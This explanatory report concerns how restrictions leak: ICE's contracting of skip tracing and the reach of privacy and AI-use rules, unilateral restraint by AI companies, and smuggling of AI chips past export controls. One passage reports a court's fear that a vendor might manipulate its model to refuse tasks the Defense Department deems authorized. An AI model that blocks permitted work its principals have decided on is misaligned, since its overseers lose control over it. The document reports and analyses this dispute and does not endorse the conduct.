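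The Privacy Act would clearly cover a company that hosts ICE's case database. A firm hired to find out where someone lives, which is called skip tracing, is a harder case. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) cites *Koch v. Schapiro* (2011), in which a court held that a contract to investigate discrimination complaints was not a contract for a system of records. Skip tracing looks similar, since ICE is paying for an address and some photographs. But a firm that receives 50,000 files a month must keep them in some searchable form, and another court might decide that it is operating a system for ICE. *Koch* is also weak authority because it arose under a different statute. In 1978, GAO, Congress's audit office, had already found that the Act's application to contractors was "not clearly understood".

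Even when the clause applies, most courts have held that people can sue only the agency for damages. One court reasoned that Congress could have added the word "remedies" to the clause if it had wanted contractors to face lawsuits. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so many of the people ICE is looking for couldn't use it. It would matter more to a citizen whom a firm mistook for one of them.

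The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but not from companies. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private research group's data were not agency records, even though federal grants had paid for the research and the agency had a right to obtain the data. In 2007 Congress extended the Act to records that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". This covers records held by a storage company, but probably not an investigator's working notes.

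The photographs that a skip tracing firm delivers to ICE are agency records, although ICE may be able to withhold them under exemptions for privacy and law enforcement. The firm's false leads and the name of the software that suggested an address probably are not agency records unless ICE obtains them or closely controls how the firm keeps them.

### The White House rules on agency AI

In April 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, issued two memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. In mid-2026 the office still listed both and listed no replacement for either.

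*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets extra duties for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used in law enforcement to track people's physical location is high-impact. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. People affected should be able to get a human review where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, which their chief AI officers can waive.

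The memorandum covers AI used "by or on behalf of" agencies, which seems broad enough to include a skip tracing firm's software. But a footnote limits it to "agencies' own use of AI", and the duties fall on agency officials. If the memorandum does cover the firm's software, ICE has to test and assess a system it may never have seen. The memorandum lets an agency without access to the underlying model do this by sending the model queries and studying the answers.

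ICE could also argue that the software isn't high-impact. Suppose the software suggests an address, and an investigator then photographs the wanted person leaving the house. ICE could say that the photograph was the principal basis for the arrest. It would have to document that determination and, where the law allows, publish a summary.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the purchasing memorandum, is clearer about contractors. It excludes AI "used incidentally by a contractor", such as a tool the contractor chooses to use but the contract doesn't require. But agencies must still set privacy terms whenever a contractor's AI handles federal information that identifies people, which would include ICE's case files. Agencies must also consider whether to make contractors disclose their use of AI.

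The same product can therefore come under different rules depending on who buys it. ICE has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to AI Solutions 87, a company that makes "AI agents" for skip tracing, according to 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents*. If ICE buys the agents for its own staff, the contract must provide for testing and monitoring, and for the high-impact safeguards where they apply. If a skip tracing firm chooses to run the same agents on ICE's files, the memorandum requires only the privacy terms, and ICE might not know the firm is using them.

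ICE can reasonably argue that any use of AI under these contracts was the firm's own choice. GovCon Wire reports that the solicitation, like the earlier draft, required firms to exhaust the available technology before visiting anyone. A lawyer could argue that this effectively required AI, but an ordinary database search is also technology.

The Fourth Amendment applies more reliably to work done by contractors. Under the private-search test, a firm that ICE pays to find someone is almost certainly acting for the government. But the amendment gives little protection here, because looking through public records and photographing a house from the street generally don't count as searches.

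| Safeguard | ICE | Skip tracing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act rules on records | Apply, with exemptions | Apply only if the firm operates a system of records for ICE |
| Criminal penalties under the Privacy Act | Apply to staff | Apply to staff on the same condition |
| Freedom of information | Applies, with exemptions | Doesn't apply to most records the firm keeps for itself |
| Testing and assessment of high-impact AI | Required unless waived | Required only if ICE puts it in the contract |
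| Privacy terms for AI that handles personal data | ICE must set them | Apply through the contract |
| Fourth Amendment | Applies | Applies to work done for ICE |

The contracts add some duties. ICE's draft required firms to obey all applicable laws and not to discuss cases with anyone else. A machine-written summary of the solicitation, *Skip Tracing Services* (2025), also lists clauses on security, data handling and confidentiality.

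### Work on an authority's behalf in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act defines law enforcement to include activities carried out by police and other law enforcement authorities "or on their behalf" to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. So if a police force hires a company to run live face recognition in a railway station, the Act's ban on that practice, which has narrow exceptions, applies as it would if officers ran the software. The Act's list of high-risk policing systems also includes systems intended for use on an authority's behalf.

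The definition would still exclude some private help. A private camera network that sent police an unprompted tip probably wouldn't be covered, although data protection law and the Act's other rules on biometric systems could restrict it. But if a European detective emailed the network a photograph and asked for a search, as officers in New Orleans did, the network would probably be acting on the police's behalf.

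Finding people in order to deport them may not be law enforcement in this sense either, because being in a country without permission isn't always a crime. The Act separately lists high-risk systems for migration authorities and those working on their behalf, but that list doesn't clearly cover software for finding the address of someone whose identity is already known.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work. A company doing such work for an intelligence service is therefore exempt, as is the service itself. The wording may respond to two 2020 rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied to phone companies that governments had ordered to keep or hand over data for national security. The court reasoned partly that the companies, not the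 state, were processing the data. The Act's wording makes that argument much harder to use for AI.

Hiring a company therefore doesn't by itself exempt work from the Act, but changing the stated purpose might. The Act doesn't define national security, and a government that suspects a protest group of planning violence could describe watching the group as either policing or national security. Under one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, an exempt system comes under the Act if someone also uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily.

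How the Act applies is less clear when only the result reaches the police. Suppose an intelligence service's contractor runs a face search and the service passes the name to a detective. The police have used the result without operating the system, a gap that some American cities also left in their face-recognition bans. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, but the Act's safeguards might not.

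### What a contract can carry

Debt collectors and private investigators have long done skip tracing, so they have experience that ICE would otherwise have to build. Hiring firms is also fast, and ICE had ten under contract about six weeks after it published the solicitation. If 14 firms each handled 50,000 cases a month, they could get through all 1.5 million in a little over two months, although there is no evidence in the orders so far that they have worked at that rate. ICE pays a fixed price for the work and can stop ordering when it has fewer cases.

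There is less evidence for the benefits. There seems to be no public comparison between the cost of the contracts and the cost of ICE doing the work itself. The Daily Beast's *ICE Giving Companies Billion-Dollar Contracts to Track Immigrants* reports that some of the firms had never worked for the government before. A new or small firm may still be good at finding addresses, but ICE would need to test its results to know.

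ICE could require that testing in its contracts. It could give each firm a sample of people whose addresses the agency already knows, measure the errors and refuse further orders to firms that make too many. It could also require firms to name every AI tool they use and to hand over their search logs, which would then become agency records that people could request. The government already uses contracts to set conditions on AI. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to update their policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with its principles.

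Such terms are hard to enforce because the people they protect aren't parties to the contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let public health facilities sue drug companies for breaking a pricing agreement with the government, even though the agreement was meant to benefit those facilities. Someone wrongly identified by a skip tracer would probably have the same trouble enforcing a testing clause. They might be able to sue the firm under state law if an investigator trespassed or harassed them, but that wouldn't help them challenge untested software.

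Enforcement is therefore mostly up to ICE, which wants addresses quickly. Biometric Update points out that commercial data can be inaccurate or out of date. If a firm confirmed 30,000 addresses in a month and 2% were wrong, officers could go to 600 wrong homes. ICE's draft proposed bonuses for speed, volume, few errors, and compliance with legal and ethical standards. But it listed no specific penalty for a wrong address, so a firm might still earn more by working faster and accepting some mistakes.

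Contract terms can extend technical duties such as testing and logging to contractors if the agency is willing to enforce them. Giving the people affected a reliable right to sue would probably take legislation. In January 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a more drastic solution, a bill to bar the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, from outsourcing work such as skip tracing (The Marshall Project, 2026). ICE would then have to do the searches itself under the rules for its own use of AI, but it could still buy addresses from a broker unless the bill also covered data purchases.

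## Restraint by a single AI company or country

A company may refuse to let customers use its AI for certain purposes, or delay building a more capable system, but neither decision binds its rivals. Similarly, a country that slows down its own AI companies does not bind companies in other countries. In both cases, the leakage rate depends on whether someone else can supply the same capability, and how soon.

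### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. They then failed to agree on how the Department could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

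Those positions conflict only over legal uses that Anthropic objects to. For example, agencies say they may buy Americans' location records without a warrant. If they are right, software that turned those records into profiles of millions of people might be lawful and still count as mass surveillance.

In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The label stops other companies from using Claude in their work on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk.

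Anthropic restricted only two kinds of use, but the Department's response applied to every use of Claude. Suppose the Department ran 1,000 tasks a day on Claude and would have added ten that Anthropic forbids. Once it changes supplier, all 1,010 tasks go elsewhere. Only the ten forbidden tasks count toward the leakage rate, but Anthropic loses the income from the other 1,000. A powerful customer can therefore make a narrow restriction very expensive.

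OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break. OpenAI says the contract allows use for all lawful purposes but also addresses mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, largely by referring to existing law and Department policy. After criticism, OpenAI said it had added wording against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before OpenAI's agreement.

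If OpenAI's wording holds, its contract preserves part of Anthropic's limit on surveillance. If OpenAI refuses a task, the Department could still send it to xAI, provided xAI's model is good enough. Nobody outside the government can tell whether this has happened, because there is no public count of the tasks that Anthropic's limits would have prevented.

### Two courts, two answers

The Department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

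| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| First ruling | March 2026: the judge blocked the designation | April 2026: the court refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August 2026: the designation was unlawful | September 2026: the designation stands, by 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. Lin noted that the Department had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

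Judge Gregory Katsas, however, wrote for the majority of the appeals court in Washington that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Department considered authorized. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

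That is a good reason to buy from somebody else, but a weaker one for applying the label, which also restricts what other contractors may use. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, notes that the Department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead invoked a rarely used statute.

The September ruling lets the Department keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said at the time that it was considering further review, and the government had already appealed the March order in San Francisco. Whatever the courts decide, other suppliers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses. This may raise the leakage rate of any future refusal, because a rival that shares the objection has more reason to keep quiet and take the contract.

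### How much time a pause can buy

When a company delays a more capable model, the important quantity is time. Suppose the leading company would reach some dangerous capability g days before its nearest rival, and it decides to wait d days. If the rival's pace doesn't change, the capability first appears somewhere in the world later by

delay = the smaller of d and g

Suppose the leading company would develop a dangerous capability on 1 March and its rival would do so on 1 April. If the leader pauses for six weeks, it develops the capability on 12 April, but the rival still develops it on 1 April. The pause delays the capability's first appearance by 31 days, and the leader is behind for the last 11 days of its pause. If the company that pauses wasn't ahead, the pause doesn't delay the first appearance at all.

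The leader's restraint may well slow the rival down or speed it up, though. A rival that trains its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called *distillation*, has less to copy while the leader waits. But the rival might also take the leader's customers and spend the income on research.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that rivals will copy the restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives an example from recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Crime prevention researchers would call this a diffusion of benefits.

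Amodei's best recent example is Anthropic's commitment to have outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. A White House accord with the industry then advocated similar steps. But the accord might have done so without Anthropic's example, and Amodei is not a neutral judge of his own strategy.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks (StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the trained parameters that a thief would need to steal. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies at the frontier are rarely more than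 a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model gives a median delay of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic stopped one stage of training but continued its research. Researchers can presumably use the six weeks to find better methods, so the model they eventually train will be better than the one they postponed.

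*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version of the model behind this estimate. That version's core calculation follows the research of a single project. It estimates how fast the project automates its coding, then its choice of experiments, and how much its supply of computing power holds it back. A delay in such a model is time lost by the project itself, so the estimate has little to do with rivals catching up. Lifland used a later version, which may treat competitors differently. If it doesn't, the two to three days are roughly d in the formula above, and the delay for the world could be even shorter.

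Other forms of restraint do better in this kind of model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how far both waiting periods would postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a 15% cap on the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable.

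| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
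| 15% cap on capabilities computing | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The pause happens once, while the waits recur with every new model and add up. They add up slowly because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

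All of these figures depend on guesses about how AI research will speed up, as the forecasters acknowledge. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, and it suggests that a company gains more time by limiting the research itself than by postponing one training run. But a delay also gives a company time to improve its security, which the table doesn't measure. If Anthropic's security improves enough in six weeks to prevent the theft of a model, the pause is worth far more than three days.

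People also disagree about when a company should use up its lead. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that without a global agreement to stop, companies that take the danger seriously should save their lead until just before superintelligence, when AI systems will be most useful for safety research. A company that stops early on principle uses up the same months with weaker AI systems.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a sensible pause is conditional. The company stops training, moves its staff to safety and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. It would lose only part of its lead, and it would test whether rivals are willing to stop. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, but SmarterX attributes this to a security incident and to signs of dangerous hacking ability in OpenAI's next model. There is no sign that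 OpenAI was responding to a competitor's restraint.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

A company can also finish a model and restrict who gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model.

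A limited release lets defenders use the model while its developer is still ahead. How much this helps depends on how many software flaws they fix before an unrestricted company offers the same ability to everyone. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in June 2026 that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though it was less clear how much better the model was at finding them.

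The head start may have been shorter than that. SmarterX reports that by August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety rules. That was about four months after the Mythos announcement. The two companies don't use a common test, so this doesn't show when OpenAI matched Mythos, but it suggests that rivals were months rather than years behind.

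Anthropic's own restriction was even shorter, lasting two months. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Protection against dangerous requests then depended on how well those safeguards worked. Two months gives a bank or a hospital little time to repair old software, although a browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days.

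### Clauses about competitors

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will have in place before they build or release more dangerous models. Some frameworks let the company use weaker safeguards if a competitor does.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed. It also had to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

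Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to hold back a model if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, partly because competitors had not made similar commitments.

Such clauses are based on concern about leakage. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, a company that refuses the same request prevents little harm and loses business. This holds only if the rival's model is about as capable and as easy to get. A second unguarded model still adds to the danger if it is better, cheaper or more widely used than the first.

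One company's use of a competitor clause can also lead others to use theirs. If one company weakens its safeguards because of a rival, a third may cite both of them. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer limits this, because two companies that both follow it can't keep undercutting each other. But under the framework, OpenAI itself decided whose safeguards were stronger. Irving points out that promises of this kind require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. The same ambiguity makes it easy for a company to find a reason to weaken its safeguards.

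### When one country slows its own companies

The formula for a pause also applies to countries, with a larger g. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In a discussion on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), StanislavKrym notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on an index of general capability. An American model had first passed that score six months earlier, on 23 April, so this one case agrees with the lower end of Amodei's range.

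An American slowdown might also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer good methods to steal. If so, the American lead would shrink by less than a day for each day of delay. The paper does not estimate how much less, which would depend on how heavily Chinese companies rely on American work.

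Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, concludes that the United States might lose little or no speed overall by slowing its AI development. He thinks a lead in months is the wrong thing to watch. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, that computing power can run more artificial researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could slow down, then speed up again and overtake China. He notes that this argument could fail, for example if export controls on chips broke down or if China pooled its computing power and the United States couldn't.

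Even on favourable assumptions, a slowdown in one country gains only limited time. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei is more optimistic about what can be done in a year or two. They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, and better figures on leakage wouldn't resolve that.

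### How governments compete over AI rules

Governments also worry that strict rules will send AI companies abroad. Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold describe how governments compete by using AI, privacy and copyright rules to favour their own industries, while companies play governments off against each other and try to shape the rules in their own interest.

Four outcomes follow from their account:

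- *Arbitrage*: rules stay different but markets stay open, so companies work from wherever the rules suit them.
- *Fragmentation*: each government insists on its own rules for its own market, and companies have to build different versions of their products or leave some markets out.
- *Clubs*: countries with similar interests agree on common rules, which removes the reason to move between them.
- *Isolation*: governments decide that too much is at stake to rely on foreigners, and they close their markets or build their own systems.

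Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold see pressure on countries to form clubs, but they expect conflicting interests to push countries towards isolation instead. They argue from the history of other fields, including privacy law and cloud computing, so their account explains governments' options better than it predicts which one governments will choose.

As with emissions trading, a club's effect on leakage depends on how much of the world's capacity it covers. A club of thirty countries without the United States or China would leave most frontier AI development outside it.

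### Do AI developers move because of regulation?

Companies often warn that they will move to avoid regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI also warned that California's bill SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. A narrower California law on frontier AI has since taken effect, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

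Evidence of companies withholding products is stronger. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its developers stayed where they were, and European customers went without the models or looked for others.

Part of the explanation is that the EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. A developer that moves from Paris to London must still comply unless it also gives up its EU customers. A rule that applied only to developers located in the EU would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

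Regulation could affect where AI companies locate even if no famous company has left. As with China's pilot carbon prices, the effect might appear first in decisions about new investment, such as where to build data centres, open offices or start companies. Those decisions also depend on electricity, investors and skilled staff. To separate the causes, a researcher could compare developers just above a law's threshold with similar ones just below it, before and after the law took effect. Apparently no one has published such a study for frontier AI, and it would have very few companies to compare.

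## Chip export controls: smuggling and rented computing

A government can also try to slow another country's AI companies by blocking sales of the chips they need. Since October 2022, exporters have needed an American licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Most of those chips are Nvidia's, and Chinese companies have kept using them in two ways. Smugglers take barred chips into China, which is diversion because it breaks the rule. Chinese companies have also paid data centres in other countries for *remote access*, which means using chips over a network without owning or receiving them. This was generally legal until November 2026.

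### What the controls bar

The October 2022 rule set performance limits for chips and restricted exports of the equipment for making advanced ones. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. A year later, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to those chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed legal until April 2025.

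| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | The requirement covers more chips, including those Nvidia had weakened for China |
| December 2024 | New controls cover more chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology |
| January 2025 | Chip factories must check more carefully whose designs they are making |
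| April 2025 | Exporters need a licence to send China the H20 |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China later restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | Officials start judging licences for some chips to China case by case |
| November 2026 | The rule on remote access takes effect, with licences for five more countries |

The controls have loosened at times as well as tightened. Officials used to refuse licences to export the chips to China by default, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended that default for certain chips. If more chips can enter China legally, the controls prevent fewer uses and smugglers have less to gain.

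### A server's route to China

Supermicro, an American company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Federal prosecutors have charged several of its employees with sending $2.5 billion worth of them to a front company, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The prosecutors allege the following route:

1. Supermicro sells the servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. On paper, Company-1 is an ordinary foreign customer.
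2. Company-1 has nowhere to store or run so many servers. It orders most of them at the direction of the Supermicro employees.
3. Brokers who work closely with the employees take the servers from Company-1 and send them to China.

At the time, an exporter needed no licence to ship such servers to an ordinary customer in Singapore or Malaysia. The shipment would be a crime if the exporter knew the servers were going on to China, but customs papers don't show whether the exporter knew.

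The prosecutors give a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth of servers reached China. Other passages in the indictment suggest they believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of servers did.

The other very large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites, which include data centres in Malaysia. Import records don't show where the other 50,000 went. They may be in China, but they could also be in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Singapore and the United States are both investigating (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

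Smaller cases sometimes have firmer evidence. In a plea deal involving the company Hao Global, for example, the parties put the number of H100 chips believed to have reached China at 1,776.

### Estimating the smuggling that nobody sees

Epoch AI measures smuggling in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A newer B200 chip counts as more than two. Public allegations through the end of 2025 total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two unproven cases, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that total.

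Epoch built two models to estimate the true amount of chip smuggling. One covers chips leaving lawful supply chains, and the other covers chips on sale in China. Almost every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two models should give similar estimates.

The diversion model starts with the allegations and discounts them, since some may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then divides what remains by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. If 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts and the detected share is a quarter, the total is 600,000. If the share is a tenth, the total is 1.5 million, and if it is 80%, the total is under 190,000.

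Epoch uses roughly this range of detection rates, with a median of about 25%. It based that figure partly on studies that put detection at about 25% for tax evasion and about 33% for corporate fraud. The comparison is reasonable because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added a share for companies that arrange their own smuggling without a dealer.

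| | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion model | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale model | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025 at the combined median, and more than half at the upper end of the interval.

The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share several cases. Earlier estimates aren't independent checks either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to CNAS's, but Epoch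 borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent, powerful models.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has since estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips, roughly twice Epoch's count for the end of 2025. Smugglers may have brought in many more chips in 2026, or the two groups may count differently.

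The leakage rate is the share of the computing power kept out by the controls that smuggling then brought in, so it depends on how much Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. By Epoch's figures, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and China had obtained about 1.2 million of them legally or from its own factories. If China would have had a fifth of the world's total without the controls, or 4.4 million, then the controls kept out 3.2 million and smuggling brought in 660,000 of those, a leakage rate of about 0.2. Epoch's interval gives a range of 0.09 to 0.5. The one-fifth share is a guess, and the calculation leaves out rented chips, but smuggling could supply a third of China's computing power and still replace only a small part of what the controls kept out.

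Prices also suggest that smuggling replaces only part of the lost supply. If barred chips were easy to get in China, they would cost about the same there as elsewhere. Epoch reports that smuggled servers may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys half to two-thirds as much computing power. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had climbed to $2.8 million by November 2026.

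### Chips made for a front company

A barred company can also have its own chips made abroad under another company's name. Since 2020, American rules have prohibited the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei, because TSMC's factories use American technology. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a piece of silicon made by TSMC. TSMC had produced a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and it stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

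The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that Huawei had obtained more than two million such pieces through front companies. These seem to be additional to Epoch's estimate, which is based only on cases involving Nvidia chips. A single design order from a seemingly legitimate customer can therefore be worth more than years of smuggling finished chips in small batches.

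A factory sees the design of the chips it makes, but it may not know who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the factory can show otherwise in one of a few permitted ways. The November 2026 rule removes some of those ways for designers from places that need a licence for AI chips. A front company with a convincing owner and address could still pass, as with Company-1.

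### The H20 ban as a test of leakage

From April to July 2025, Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the H20, which had been their main lawful source of Nvidia computing power. The ban began and ended on known dates, so researchers should be able to compare the legal imports lost with the extra smuggling.

The lost imports can be estimated from Epoch's report that China had bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban, equal to about 220,000 H100s. Over roughly 14 months, that averages 47,000 H100-equivalents per three months. But demand was rising, and in May 2025 Nvidia told investors that it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in a single quarter, which is 98,000 H100-equivalents at the same dollars per H100-equivalent. The number of uses removed, R, is probably between those two figures.

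The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of barred chips into China during the ban. Epoch converts that to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing that by the 47,000 the ban removed gives a leakage rate of 0.94, which would mean that smuggling replaced nearly all of them.

That figure is misleading because smuggling was already under way, and only the extra smuggling that the ban caused belongs in D, the displaced use. Epoch's model estimates that about 52,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in the last quarter of 2024, more than the *Financial Times* found during the ban. This doesn't show that the ban caused no extra smuggling, because Epoch's figure includes an allowance for undetected smuggling and the newspaper's doesn't.

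A fairer comparison uses Epoch's figures for both periods. Its estimate for 2025 averages 120,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, or 68,000 more than at the end of 2024. Much of that increase came from better chips, and smugglers would presumably have switched to Nvidia's newest models even without the ban. The number of chips rose by only about 14,000 a quarter, which at their average computing power is 24,000 H100-equivalents a quarter.

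| How to count the extra smuggling | D | Leakage rate if R is 47,000 | Leakage rate if R is 98,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported smuggling, with nothing subtracted | 44,000 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Reported smuggling minus Epoch's figure for late 2024 | Below zero | Below zero | Below zero |
| Epoch's average for 2025 minus late 2024 | 68,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| The same, counting only the additional chips | 24,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

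The last row seems the most defensible, but is still weak evidence. It uses an average for all of 2025, and smuggling during the months of the ban may have been well above or below that average. Epoch also raised its assumption about the largest dealers for those months after reading the *Financial Times* report, so its model can't independently confirm that smuggling increased.

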